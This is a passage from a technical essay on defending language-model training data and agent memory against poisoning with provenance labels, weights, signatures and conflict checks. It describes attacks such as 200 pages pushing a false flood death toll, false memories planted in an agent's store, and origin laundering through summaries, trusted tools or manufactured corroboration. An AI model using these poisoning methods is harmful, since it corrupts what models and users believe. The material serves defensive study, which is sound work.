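Several teams have since added source information to realistic pretraining text, mostly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document began with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% used documents without domain names so the model would also work on ordinary text.

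*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses performed as well on average across nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as a standard model did after 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or the document's topic and format did not noticeably speed up training. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the domain name alone helps, but less than the full address. The domain tends to indicate format and quality, and the rest of the address the topic.

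These results show that models can use source labels at a realistic scale, but general performance doesn't show which of two contradictory claims a model has learned. An "attested" label also carries much less information than a web address and is closer to a quality score, which didn't help.

Labels can also harm performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, models trained with labels did as well as those trained without them. Many factual questions are short, such as one about a flood's death toll.

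If the 200 pages appear in the final stage, which has no labels, the model learns from them with nothing to distinguish them from attested text. A developer could use only attested documents in that stage or limit the share of unattested ones, though limiting the share would be a form of weighting.

### When a warning fails

Models may learn a source's claims even when the source is labelled unreliable. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news article, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents that made six false claims and also denied them. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. The models still tended to treat the claims as true, even when the documents repeated the warning many times or appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy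 website. When a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, the models predicted that Sheeran would win easily.

Stating the correct fact worked better, but when the documents named the real winner, the models still expressed the false belief 39.9% of the time on average across the six claims. This result, like Tian and Rizoiu's correction experiment, supports keeping attested sources that contradict a false claim.

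The result doesn't necessarily contradict implicit meta-learning, because the two experiments measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model learned less from an unreliable tag than from a reliable one, but not that it learned nothing from the unreliable tag. Their model had also seen thousands of examples in which the tags predicted the right answers, whereas a model may not have seen similar examples for a warning in ordinary words.

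It is unclear how far the problem extends to ordinary pretraining. In the LessWrong discussion *negation neglect*, a commenter asked whether a model would learn that Sheeran had won a medal if he won one in a novel it was trained on and nobody had written that this was untrue. If models usually separate fiction from fact in such cases, labels may work better in pretraining than the fine-tuning result suggests.

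### Could labels replace weights?

A developer could stop attackers from writing the labels themselves by reserving special tokens that web text cannot produce. *DebugLM* (2026) similarly gives each training dataset a single-token tag. The model learns to answer normally in one mode and to name the dataset behind an answer in another, so that developers can trace unwanted behaviour to its source. The same tags could record attestation, but they would not by themselves make a model rely less on unattested text.

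The model would have to learn from experience which label is more reliable, and ordinary web text may not teach it. Most pages, attested or not, are probably right about uncontroversial matters such as the capital of France, so pages with either label would be about equally accurate across the corpus. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the tags had no effect when each was right only half the time, because they no longer distinguished true definitions from false ones.

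A developer could instead attach a warning label only to unattested pages that contradict an attested source. That label might be a more useful indicator of reliability, but the developer would first have to find the contradictions, which is also the difficult part of applying weights. An attacker could also try to make the labelled pages seem more reliable by having them agree with the majority on other subjects, a weakness that experiments by Li and colleagues exposed.

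Labels are still too uncertain to replace weights. The decisive test would train models on the same contradictions using labels, weights or both, and increase the number of unattested pages from one to several hundred. The models would then answer questions without labels, as they usually would in practice.

Until someone runs that test, a developer who wants labels could use them alongside an occupancy cap, which would still limit the influence of the 200 pages if the labels had no effect.

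## Tests of defences that use provenance

Researchers have tested provenance-based defences on small classifiers and on the stored memory of AI agents. None of these experiments trained a language model on contradictory text while giving less weight to the unattested side, but they show several ways such a rule can succeed or fail.

### Removing one source at a time

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) presented what they believed was the first defence to use provenance to filter out poisoned training data. They had in mind settings such as sensor networks, where an attacker can take over some devices but not all. They assumed that the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy and can't forge the record of which device sent which data.

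One version of the method is for partly trusted data, where someone has verified a small set of data points. It works as follows:

1. Group the untrusted data by some feature of its origin, such as the device or user account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one of the groups.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, drop the group. Then repeat the test for the next group.

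The other version is for unverified data. The developer randomly splits each group's data evenly between a training set and an evaluation set, then tests the groups in the same way. When testing a group, the developer leaves its data out of the evaluation set so that a poisoned source isn't evaluated on its own data.

In a small simulation, removing the poisoned data from training moved the model's decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But when the source's false labels stayed in the evaluation set, measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the method would have kept the source. With those labels removed as well, accuracy rose to 93%. This simulation is the only evidence for the fully untrusted version.

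The main experiments tested the partly trusted version on two-class classifiers. In one test, poisoning 200 of 1,000 training points lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it did nearly as well as a model trained only on clean data.

The next table shows how accuracy varied with the share of compromised devices and the amount of data from each device. The comparison method, Calibrated RONI, evaluates each data point by its effect on the model.

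| Devices compromised | Points per device | No defence | Grouping by device | Calibrated RONI | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 50 | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 70 | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| 40% | 10 | 50.0% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 50 | 50.0% | 73.8% | 50.0% | 92.7% |
| 40% | 70 | 50.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% |

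Grouping by device helped most when the attack was severe enough to reduce the undefended model to guessing. Against a mild attack it could lower accuracy, because wrongly dropping an uncompromised device discards all of its data. With 50 data points per device and 10% of devices compromised, the defended model was less accurate than the undefended one.

The method would probably miss the 200 flood pages if each came from a different website. Even if the trusted set contained a question about the death toll, removing one site would leave 199 others that give figure B. The model would still answer B and its accuracy would not change, so every site would pass the test. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work. A developer who knew that one person owned all 200 sites could remove them as a group, and the effect would then be obvious.

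They also suggested starting with a model trained on trusted data and adding one untrusted source at a time. They expected this to work better when much of the untrusted data is poisoned, but did not test it. Either approach requires a training run for every source, which is impractical for a large language model trained on a vast number of websites.

### What a signed pipeline protects

The defence by Baracaldo and colleagues depends on provenance records that an attacker can't forge. Stokes and colleagues designed a system called VAMP to supply such records for datasets, training software and finished models.

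The creator of a dataset signs a manifest that contains hashes of the data and its labels. Before training, the developer checks these hashes and those of the software. The developer then signs a manifest for the finished model, with pointers to everything used to make it. Users can check the model before running it. A separate ledger records the order in which people published the manifests.

This reveals changes to a dataset and also protects against someone who adds a hidden fault to the training software or replaces the finished model. After an attack, if a signed dataset turns out to be false, a developer could use the pointers to find the models that depend on it.

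VAMP's design assumes that the certificates, its own servers, the ledger and the operating system of every computer involved are trustworthy. It would also preserve the 200 flood pages if a dataset's creator had collected and signed them. Stokes and colleagues built the system but did not test whether it makes any poisoning attack less successful, so their work shows that signing a pipeline is feasible but not how much it helps.

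They also note that identifying signers is easier for machine learning than for online media, because there are far fewer datasets and models than media files. That advantage disappears if the signatures have to cover each web page in a corpus.

### Combining provenance with other scores

ANML, the system that multiplies scores for consistency, verification, reputation and age, comes closer to the proposal because its scores affect training directly. Zahn and colleagues tested it with small neural networks on five standard datasets of 178 to 32,561 items. They simulated both the bad data and the trust scores.

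The main test used a dataset of 178 wines, with 30% of the training items given a random wrong label. Without a defence, the model misclassified 26.0% of test items. The consistency score alone reduced this to 12.4%, adding the verification score reduced it to 7.6%, and also adding reputation reduced it to 4.6%. The consistency score comes from Krum, an existing method that favours items whose gradients (the changes each item would make to the model) resemble those of their neighbours.

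ANML calculates a weight for each item, but these experiments used the weights only to select the top 70% of items for training. The results are therefore evidence for exclusion rather than down-weighting. When all the data was clean, discarding part of it raised the error from 1.9% to 2.9%.

The benefit was much smaller on some of the larger datasets. On the largest, a census dataset, the error fell from 18.9% without a defence to 17.3%. On another, a dataset of forest types, Krum alone raised the error from 29.3% to 34.1%, and the trust scores brought it down to 28.8%.

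Provenance scores also have to be fairly accurate to help. Zahn and colleagues varied the correlation between the trust scores and the true quality of the wine data:

| Correlation with true quality | Error with ANML | Change in error compared with Krum alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 85% higher |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 31% higher |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 3% lower |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 40% lower |
| 1.0 | 3.1% | 74% lower |

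The break-even point was therefore close to 0.5. Zahn and colleagues assume that scientific credentials reach 0.6 to 0.8 but did not measure any. Placing "attested" on this scale would require checking attested and unattested claims against known answers.

Another experiment supports judging sources rather than individual items. Ten contributors, four of them malicious, supplied images of handwritten digits. When the malicious contributors' errors became harder to spot, the improvement from judging items individually fell from 57.5% to 16.7%. The improvement from judging contributors rose from 74.3% to 87.8%, because many ambiguous items from the same source can together reveal a pattern.

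Attackers with fake credentials were more damaging. When they obtained high verification and reputation scores, a version of ANML that averages the credentials with the consistency score had an error of 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for Krum alone. Zahn and colleagues therefore added a check that ignores the credentials if they don't correlate with the consistency scores. This reduced the error to 9.3%.

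That safeguard could backfire in the flood example. If 200 pages repeat the same claim in similar words, their gradients will be similar, and Krum will rate them as highly consistent. The three attested sources that give A will look like outliers. Sources with high credentials would then have low consistency scores, so the check would discard the credentials and rely on consistency, which favours the attacker. Zahn and colleagues mostly tested incorrect labels chosen at random, which don't reinforce one another in this way.

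### False statements in an agent's memory

The most direct test of a provenance weight comes from systems that store information from earlier conversations and retrieve it when an AI agent needs it. In these systems, the weight affects what the model reads but not its parameters, so applying the results to training is an inference.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi helps to build. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. Each history had about 250 exchanges. For each question, Aegis retrieved the 15 highest-ranked memories and passed them to a language model, which had to answer from those alone.

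Karunanidhi asked another model to invent a wrong answer to each question and write three ordinary-looking exchanges that included it. For example, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the false memories gave the number as 15. The false memories reused the question's wording but contained no hidden instructions, and nobody refined them against the retrieval system. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored text.

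Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. Aegis screens the content of every new memory. The same screening detected 83.2% of the malicious instructions in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that better screening would not solve this, because nothing in the text shows whether 15 playlists or 20 is correct. A screening system would already need to have that answer. In a related result, *SMSR* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable attacker can always get a memory past a fixed filter that judges memories only by their content at retrieval.

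The defence therefore depended on how Aegis ranked the memories. Aegis gave extra points to trusted memories, and it set the level of trust by how a memory arrived. Text from the user's own conversations counted as "internal", while web pages and the output of outside tools counted as "untrusted". The false memories were untrusted. The table below includes two later tests in which some of the untrusted material was true.

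| What was in the memory | Provenance weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Off | 0.850 |
| False statements | Off | 0.300 |
| False statements | 0.15, the shipped setting | 0.317 |
| False statements | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| False statements and harmless untrusted text | Off | 0.317 |
| False statements and harmless untrusted text | 0.35 | 0.700 |
| No false statements, but the true evidence is untrusted | Off | 0.858 |
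| No false statements, but the true evidence is untrusted | 0.35 | 0.042 |

The shipped setting had no detectable effect. The larger weight recovered some accuracy, but it made the memory nearly useless when the true evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel. That evidence reached the model for none of the 120 questions. The model usually said it didn't know, which is safer than inventing an answer.

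In the test that produced the 0.700 result, the harmless untrusted text never contained the answer, so hiding untrusted text removed distractions as well as false statements. Karunanidhi calls the figure an upper bound on the benefit.

### The margin formula

Aegis ranks a memory by adding several terms. The ones that matter here are its similarity to the question, $s$, and its trust level, $\tau$:

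$$\text{score} = w_s s + w_t \tau + \text{other terms}$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weights on similarity and trust. An internal memory has a trust level of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory with similarity $s_u$ outranks an internal one with similarity $s_m$ when

$$w_s s_u > w_s s_m + 0.7\,w_t$$

or, after rearranging,

$$s_u - s_m > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

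The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs. With the shipped weights, $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, the margin is 0.175. The false memories exceeded this margin because they echoed the question, which gave them a lead of 0.32 over the true evidence. With $w_t = 0.35$ and $w_s = 0.45$, the margin is 0.544, which is larger than their lead.

But the formula applies to harmless untrusted memories too. Similarity can't exceed 1, so with the larger weight no untrusted memory can outrank an internal one whose similarity is above 0.456. A chat history on one subject can easily have 15 internal memories that similar to the question, and they would fill every available place even if none of them contained the answer.

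This also helps explain why the larger weight did not fully restore accuracy in the first test. False statements still made up 8.8% of the retrieved memories, an average of about 1.3 out of 15. An untrusted memory that no longer ranks first can still rank in the top 15.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula is usable. The margin must be greater than 0.32 to stop an attacker with a lead of 0.32, but then honest untrusted evidence with a smaller lead also loses. An attacker who refined the wording could probably gain a larger lead and force the margin higher. The argument is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two settings, one system and one similarity measure. A setting between the two might have done better against this attack.

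### Why a cap might do better

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a cap on how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted. An attacker could not exceed the cap by matching the question more closely, and some places would still be reserved for untrusted evidence. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

The size of the cap would probably matter a great deal. The attack used three of the 15 places, or 20%, so a cap of 20% would have changed nothing. A cap of one place would be stricter, but the false memories ranked first for every question when the provenance weight was off, so a false memory would usually take that place even if honest untrusted memories were also candidates. With the larger provenance weight, an average of only 1.3 false memories per question remained, but accuracy was still just 0.475. One false statement may therefore do considerable damage, particularly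 when the model is given no sign that it could be false.

A cap would help more when all the untrusted material is honest. One reserved place would give the model at least some of the evidence that the larger weight had excluded, though the model might still fail on questions that require several pieces of evidence.

For training, the closest parallel is a pipeline that scores documents, adds points for provenance and keeps the highest-scoring ones until it has enough text. Unattested documents could then disappear entirely, as the true evidence did in Aegis. The danger is smaller with a weight in the training loss, because documents don't compete for a limited number of places. If every document about a village dialect has a weight of 0.01, the model still learns from them, but less strongly. So the collapse to 0.042 is a reason for caution about ranking and selection, but it doesn't show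 that every form of down-weighting would fail the same way.

### How a claim can gain authority it doesn't deserve

These tests assume the provenance labels are correct. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), a system that judged reliability by how a statement sounds gave a confidently worded false statement a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1.

Singh therefore scores each statement twice, once by its content and once by its source, and uses the lower score. Confident wording can't make up for a weak source in the way that similarity could in Aegis. Under a flood of false statements, the attack's success rate stayed at 0%, while it reached 100% against simpler systems. Singh describes the protection as bounded. One likely reason is that, as in the flood calculation, enough reports from a weak channel can outweigh a few trusted ones if the system treats them as independent.

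The defence also requires a system to remember that a statement came from an untrusted source after someone has copied or rewritten it, which Singh did not implement. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies this problem and describes three ways for an attacker to hide a statement's origin:

- **Summaries.** An agent reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note now looks like the agent's own.
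- **Trusted tools.** A trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it as part of its output.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies appear to confirm one another.

When an item enters the memory, Louck's system labels it by the channel it came through. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, however it is worded and whichever tool repeats it. The agent can't use an untrusted value for an important action, such as a payment, unless at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user approves that specific action.

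When two independent trusted parties must agree on a value, an attacker who compromises only one of them can't get a false value accepted. Adding untrusted copies doesn't help the attacker either, because only trusted parties count. The parties are independent only if they have separate identities, separate management and no shared source of information.

Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted parties:

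| What the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted party | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 2 | 67% |
| Two parties in the same domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two parties in the same domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 3 | 0% |

The results in the middle of the table matter most for the proposal. They correspond to the case where two attested A sources reprinted one news agency's report.

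In a wider test with eight language models, attacks that hid a statement's origin succeeded 68% of the time, both without a defence and with one based on content. They succeeded 47% of the time against a defence that tracked where statements came from but could lose that information. None succeeded against Louck's system, which still allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation and required the user's approval for the others.

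### What Louck's proof covers

Louck also checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted item caused an important action without the required confirmation or approval. When Louck replaced the rule with one based on content or on a record that an attacker could break, TLC found an attack in which an untrusted statement was stored, paraphrased and acted on. It also found a failure when the system didn't label items on arrival.

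TLC then checked that a single step can't take the model from a safe state to an unsafe one, even if the safe state is one the system would never normally reach. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions, but no program has verified that extension. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct when items arrive, so it can't show that a developer has identified the trusted parties correctly.

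The guarantee covers only the agent's actions. Untrusted memories can still influence what the agent tells a user, and Louck reports that this influence remained high under every defence tested. False answers are the main concern for a training corpus, so one can infer little from the 0% success rate about how well a similar rule would protect a model from learning the wrong death toll.

The ways of hiding an origin have close parallels in training data. A developer who uses a language model to rewrite web pages and then signs the results might make unattested claims look attested. A newspaper's signature might also cover its readers' comments. Under Louck's rule, the text would keep the lower level of trust in both cases. But the rule would be difficult to apply strictly, because a developer usually sees only the finished article, whereas an agent's software can record what goes into a summary.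 Much good reporting also starts with witnesses who never sign anything, and it would be a mistake to treat every article based on their accounts as unattested.

The confirmation rule also needs to change. In the flood example, two attested sources give figure B. If they are independent, a rule that restores full weight to any claim with two confirmations would restore full weight to all 200 pages, and B would return to 98.5%. The developer would have to count the confirmations as support for the claim without increasing the weight of every page that repeats it.

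## Checking provenance and conflict across a training corpus

All of these defences rely on correct labels. For a corpus of 10 billion pages, software has to produce the labels before other pipeline steps destroy the evidence. Suppose one of the three sources that give figure A for the flood's death toll is a newspaper article with a C2PA manifest. The pipeline has to fetch the page, verify its manifest, save the result, extract the text, remove duplicates, look for contradictions and assign a weight.

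### Inside a C2PA manifest

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, builds a manifest from assertions, or statements about a file, such as how someone made or edited it. The signer's software lists the assertions in a record and signs it. One assertion contains a hash of the content, so the manifest matches only that file.

A manifest can also refer to the manifests of "ingredients", the earlier works that went into a file. This could help identify attested sources that copy one another. If two of the A newspapers listed the same news agency report as an ingredient, a developer could count them as one source. But publishers choose what to record, and C2PA lets a later signer remove some of an ingredient's assertions if the new manifest notes the removal.

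### Attaching a manifest to text

Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, added a way to embed manifests in plain text. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to Encypher, a company that maintains a free software library for them and sells related services.

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's header section, either in full or as a link to a separate file | The page, apart from any embedded manifest |
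| Structured text, such as source code or Markdown | In a marked block inside a comment or the file's opening metadata, in full or as a link | The file's exact bytes, apart from that block |
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | The visible text, after standardising how its characters are encoded |

The plain-text method uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally change how the preceding character looks. Each selector stands for one byte of the manifest, so the manifest can survive copying and pasting. Most of these characters take four bytes, so a 10-kilobyte manifest adds about 39 kilobytes to the text. A pipeline that doesn't remove them would train the model on 10,000 invisible characters.

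In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the Unicode Consortium committee responsible for the standard that this use of variation selectors breaks its rules, although they thought it unlikely to disrupt text search. The committee discussed the method's fragility and security, and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. The HTML method is the relevant one for most web pages.

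### From the web server to a stored result

The newspaper page would go through these steps:

1. **Fetch.** The crawler saves the page's exact bytes and the server's response headers, which may say where the manifest is. If the manifest is in a separate file, the crawler fetches that too, because it may have disappeared by the time anyone trains on the page.
2. **Check the signing time.** The verifier looks for a trusted timestamp. C2PA requires this before the certificate check, because the timestamp determines whether an expired certificate still counts.
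3. **Check the certificate.** The verifier follows the chain of certificates to an authority on its list. The list may limit its trust in an authority to certain dates.
4. **Check the signature.** The verifier uses the public key in the certificate.
5. **Check for revocation.** An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance after a theft of the private key. Ideally, the signer asked the authority for a signed status report just before signing and put it in the manifest. Otherwise, the verifier can ask the authority online.
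6. **Check the content.** The verifier hashes the page and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
7. **Store the result.** The pipeline saves the signer's identity, the signing time, the outcome of every check and the date of the checks.

A page can pass C2PA validation even if the verifier hasn't established whether its signing certificate was revoked. Under C2PA's rules, a verifier treats a certificate as not revoked if the issuer provides no way to check. If the verifier skips the online check or gets no reply, it logs an informational status rather than a failure. A training pipeline should therefore store "unknown" as a separate revocation result.

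The developer would also have to check certificates again before each training run and treat pages signed after a key was stolen as unattested. If a thief signs pages in April and the authority revokes the certificate in May, a status report from April will still show the certificate as good.

A failed content check does not show that a page is hostile. C2PA notes that the verifier can't distinguish changed content from a manifest that belongs to a different file. A news site could break its own signature when its server inserts advertisements or new comments into a page.

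### A trusted signature may only identify software

C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it passes the signature, date and other checks, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to an authority on the verifier's list. Anyone can create their own certificate, so a developer should accept only trusted manifests.

However, C2PA's default list is for authorities that certify hardware and software. A trusted manifest on the newspaper page might therefore identify only the program that signed it. An attacker could then run 200 pages through the same kind of program and get 200 trusted manifests. If the pipeline counted each manifest as an attested source, the attack would succeed even though the signatures were valid.

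The proposal depends on identifying the organisation responsible for a page. C2PA lets verifiers add other authorities and individual certificates they choose to trust, so a developer could build its own list of publishers. The developer would also have to record which publishers share an owner.

The publisher's name should come from the certificate or that list. C2PA distinguishes assertions the signer made from those its software only gathered, so the signer may never have vouched for a name that appears elsewhere in the manifest.

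### Why verification has to come before extraction

Text extraction removes menus, formatting code and the page's header section, where the manifest or its link is stored. Even if the pipeline saved the manifest separately, the extracted text would no longer match the signed hash. In plain text, the manifest is stored as invisible characters, so a cleaning step that deletes such characters would delete the manifest.

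Common Crawl distributes its data both as raw responses and as extracted text. The publisher's signature covers the raw page, so a developer who starts with the extracted text can't perform the content check. Someone has to verify the raw page first and then record which program extracted the text from it. The reliability of that new record depends on the developer being honest and the program working correctly.

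The hash may also leave out part of the page. C2PA permits exclusions for the manifest and for descriptive metadata, and makes the signer's software responsible for ensuring that nothing harmful can be inserted in the excluded bytes. If a manifest declares additional exclusions, the verifier reports them but doesn't reject the page. The pipeline should extract text only from the bytes the hash covers.

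### Keeping the label attached

Each extracted passage needs an identifier that links it to its provenance record. The safest design keeps the record outside the text, where no cleaning program can delete it. Several later steps could still attach the wrong label or lose the right one:

- **Exact duplicates.** If a blog copies the newspaper article word for word, the pipeline should keep one copy with the newspaper's label. If it keeps the blog's copy and discards the record, attested text becomes unattested.
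- **Near duplicates.** Many pipelines also remove documents that are almost the same. A copy that changes A to B may differ from the original by a single number, so it should not inherit the newspaper's label. The pipeline also has to check for contradictions before merging such documents, or it could throw away the article and keep the altered copy.
- **Splitting and mixing.** Developers cut documents into pieces and combine them into training sequences. One sequence may contain attested and unattested text, so each token needs its own weight.
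- **Rewriting.** Louck's rule for agent memory applies here too: a model's rewrite of an unattested page stays unattested.

The pipeline assigns the weight last because an occupancy cap depends on how many unattested pages make the same kind of claim. If the next crawl adds another 200 flood pages, for example, the weight of each page falls from 0.0025 to 0.00125. The pipeline should therefore store provenance permanently but recalculate weights for each training run.

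### Other ways to record provenance

An ordinary secure connection lets a crawler confirm that it has reached the right website, but doesn't let it prove to others what the website sent. The crawler and the website share the keys that protect the page in transit, so the crawler could have forged its saved copy. A signed HTTP response solves this because the website signs it with its own private key, which the crawler doesn't have.

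The following table compares this with other methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed HTTP response | The holder of a website's key sent this content | Who owns the website, and who wrote the content |
| Publisher registry | An accountable body says that an organisation controls certain websites or keys | Whether a particular page is authentic |
| Dataset hash list | A file is the same as the one the list's creator saw | Where the file came from |
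| Merkle tree | An item belongs to one exact version of a dataset | Why the item was included |
| Transparency log | A record was public by a certain time, and nobody has secretly changed it since | Whether the record is correct |

The proposal's counting depends on who controls each source, and only a registry addresses that. A registry works best with a signature, because the registry can identify the publisher and the signature can link that publisher to the page.

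A Merkle tree is a compact alternative to a hash list. The developer hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any item changes the root. To show that an item belongs to the dataset, the developer provides one hash from each level of the tree. For 10 billion items, that is 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes, whereas the full list of 32-byte hashes would take 320 gigabytes.

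In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) proposes a hash tree to protect a dataset of about 9,600 traffic recordings. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Each item's hash in the tree covers both its audio and its label. The developer signs the root and can publish it in an append-only log, and the training program stops if the root doesn't match. This would detect labels changed after the signing, but not labels that were wrong from the start. A developer of a language model could include each page's provenance record in its hash, so that the check would also detect an unattested page later relabelled as attested.

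Dahme also warns that a future quantum computer could break common signature methods and let an attacker forge old provenance records. C2PA accepts certificates based on RSA and elliptic curves, and neither would be safe. One precaution, which Dahme takes, is to verify pages now, put the results in a Merkle tree and sign its root with a method designed to resist quantum computers. The whole corpus then needs only one such signature.

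### The cost of verification

*High-speed high-security signatures* (Bernstein, Duif and colleagues, 2011) introduced Ed25519, one of the signature methods C2PA accepts. In the paper's tests, checking one signature on a short message took 273,364 processor cycles, or 114 microseconds on a 2.4 GHz chip. At that speed, checking 10 billion signatures would take about 13 days on one processor core, or 19 minutes on 1,000. Checking signatures in batches of 64 roughly halved the time. Other signature methods and newer chips will give different figures, but the total would have to be hundreds of times larger to matter much to a company that trains large models.

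In addition to the manifest's own signature, the timestamp, the revocation report and each certificate in the chain have signatures to check. Many pages share certificates, so the pipeline can check those once and reuse the result. That leaves perhaps three signatures per page, which would take about an hour to check on 1,000 cores.

Hashing the pages takes a similar amount of computing time. If the average page is 100 kilobytes and a core hashes 500 megabytes per second, 10 billion pages take 23 days on one core, or 33 minutes on 1,000.

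Online revocation checks take much longer because the verifier has to wait for replies. At a tenth of a second each, 10 billion requests made one at a time would take 32 years. Running 10,000 at once would reduce that to 28 hours but put a heavy load on the certificate authorities. Checking each certificate only once is far more practical. If the corpus contained 50 million certificates, checking them 1,000 at a time would take about an hour and a half. Manifests stored in separate files could be a larger burden, since the crawler would have to download up to 10 billion more files.

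### The cost of finding contradictions

Comparing claims is a much bigger task because a program has to interpret the text. Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters reads a corpus of 10 billion pages, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and writes a 200-token list of the factual claims on each page. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. On graphics processors (GPUs) that each perform 200 trillion useful operations per second, this would take about 267,000 GPU-hours. That is 11 days on 1,000 GPUs, or roughly $530,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

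This takes much more computation than checking signatures, but much less than training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same pages would take about 30 times as much, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token.

If each page contains ten claims, the corpus contains 100 billion. Checking every claim against every other would require $5 \times 10^{21}$ comparisons. A GPU that made 10,000 comparisons per second would need 16 billion years.

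The rule makes most of these comparisons unnecessary, because only a contradiction with an attested source triggers the discount. Suppose 1% of the claims are attested, and the pipeline compares each of the others with at most five attested claims on the same subject. That leaves about 500 billion comparisons, which would take 14,000 GPU-hours at the same speed.

| Task for 10 billion pages | Estimated work |
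|---|---|
| Checking one signature per page | 316 core-hours |
| Checking three signatures per page | 950 core-hours |
| Hashing every page | 560 core-hours |
| Online revocation check for every page | 278,000 hours of waiting |
| Online revocation check for every certificate | 1,400 hours of waiting |
| Extracting claims | 267,000 GPU-hours |
| Comparing all claims with each other | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ GPU-hours |
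| Comparing unattested claims with attested ones | 14,000 GPU-hours |

Apart from the single-signature time, these figures rest on assumptions and could easily be off by a factor of ten. Even so, claim extraction would probably still take the most computation of any unavoidable step. The developer could reduce that computation by first using a less demanding program to find unattested pages that discuss the same subjects as attested ones, and extracting claims only from those.

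### How conflict detection can go wrong

The result depends on which attested claims the pipeline compares. Search tools often return the most similar text, so a page saying that the flood killed B people would match the two attested B sources most closely. If the search stopped there, the pipeline would find agreement and leave the page at full weight. To avoid this, the pipeline should group claims by the question they answer, such as how many people a particular flood killed, and compare all the attested answers.

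Sources can differ without contradicting each other. Two reports may give different death tolls because one appeared three days later, or because one covers a single town and the other the whole region. A report of "at least ten dead" is also compatible with a report of 14. Comparing claims reliably requires the date, place and scope of each, which extraction may lose.

Small error rates also add up. With ten claims per page and five comparisons per claim, each page requires 50 comparisons. If the detector wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them, and its errors are independent, about 39% of pages that contradict nothing will get less weight. An error rate of 0.1% would still affect about 5% of these pages.

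The developer can limit the damage by discounting only the sentence that contains the claim and leaving the rest of the page at full weight. An amateur village history would then have less influence on what the model learns about one disputed date, but not on what it learns about the local dialect. But the page may also repeat the claim indirectly. If a flood page says that B people died and later mentions that half of them were children, training on the second sentence also reinforces the false total, and the detector may miss it. An attacker who knows how the extractor works could make every false claim indirectly.

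Extraction can also fail on attested pages. If a newspaper reports that officials denied a death toll of B, and the extractor records B as the newspaper's own figure, the pipeline will discount pages that give the correct toll, A. Developers would need to measure these errors on hand-checked pages, separately for each language, before applying weights to a whole corpus.

### Old archives without signatures

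A newspaper printed in 1931 has no digital signature from that year, and nobody can create one now. C2PA allows someone to add a trusted timestamp later as "proof of existence", but this shows only that the file existed when the authority issued the timestamp.

An archive can instead attest to its own holdings. It would scan the newspapers, build a Merkle tree from the scans and sign the root. For a collection of a million scans, that one signature and 20 hashes would be enough to show that a given scan belongs to it. The signature shows which archive vouched for the scan, so the provenance record should separately name the newspaper that published the original. Otherwise, two newspapers that disagreed in 1931 would look like one source. If software converts the scans to text, that text needs its own record, because a misread digit could create a false contradiction.

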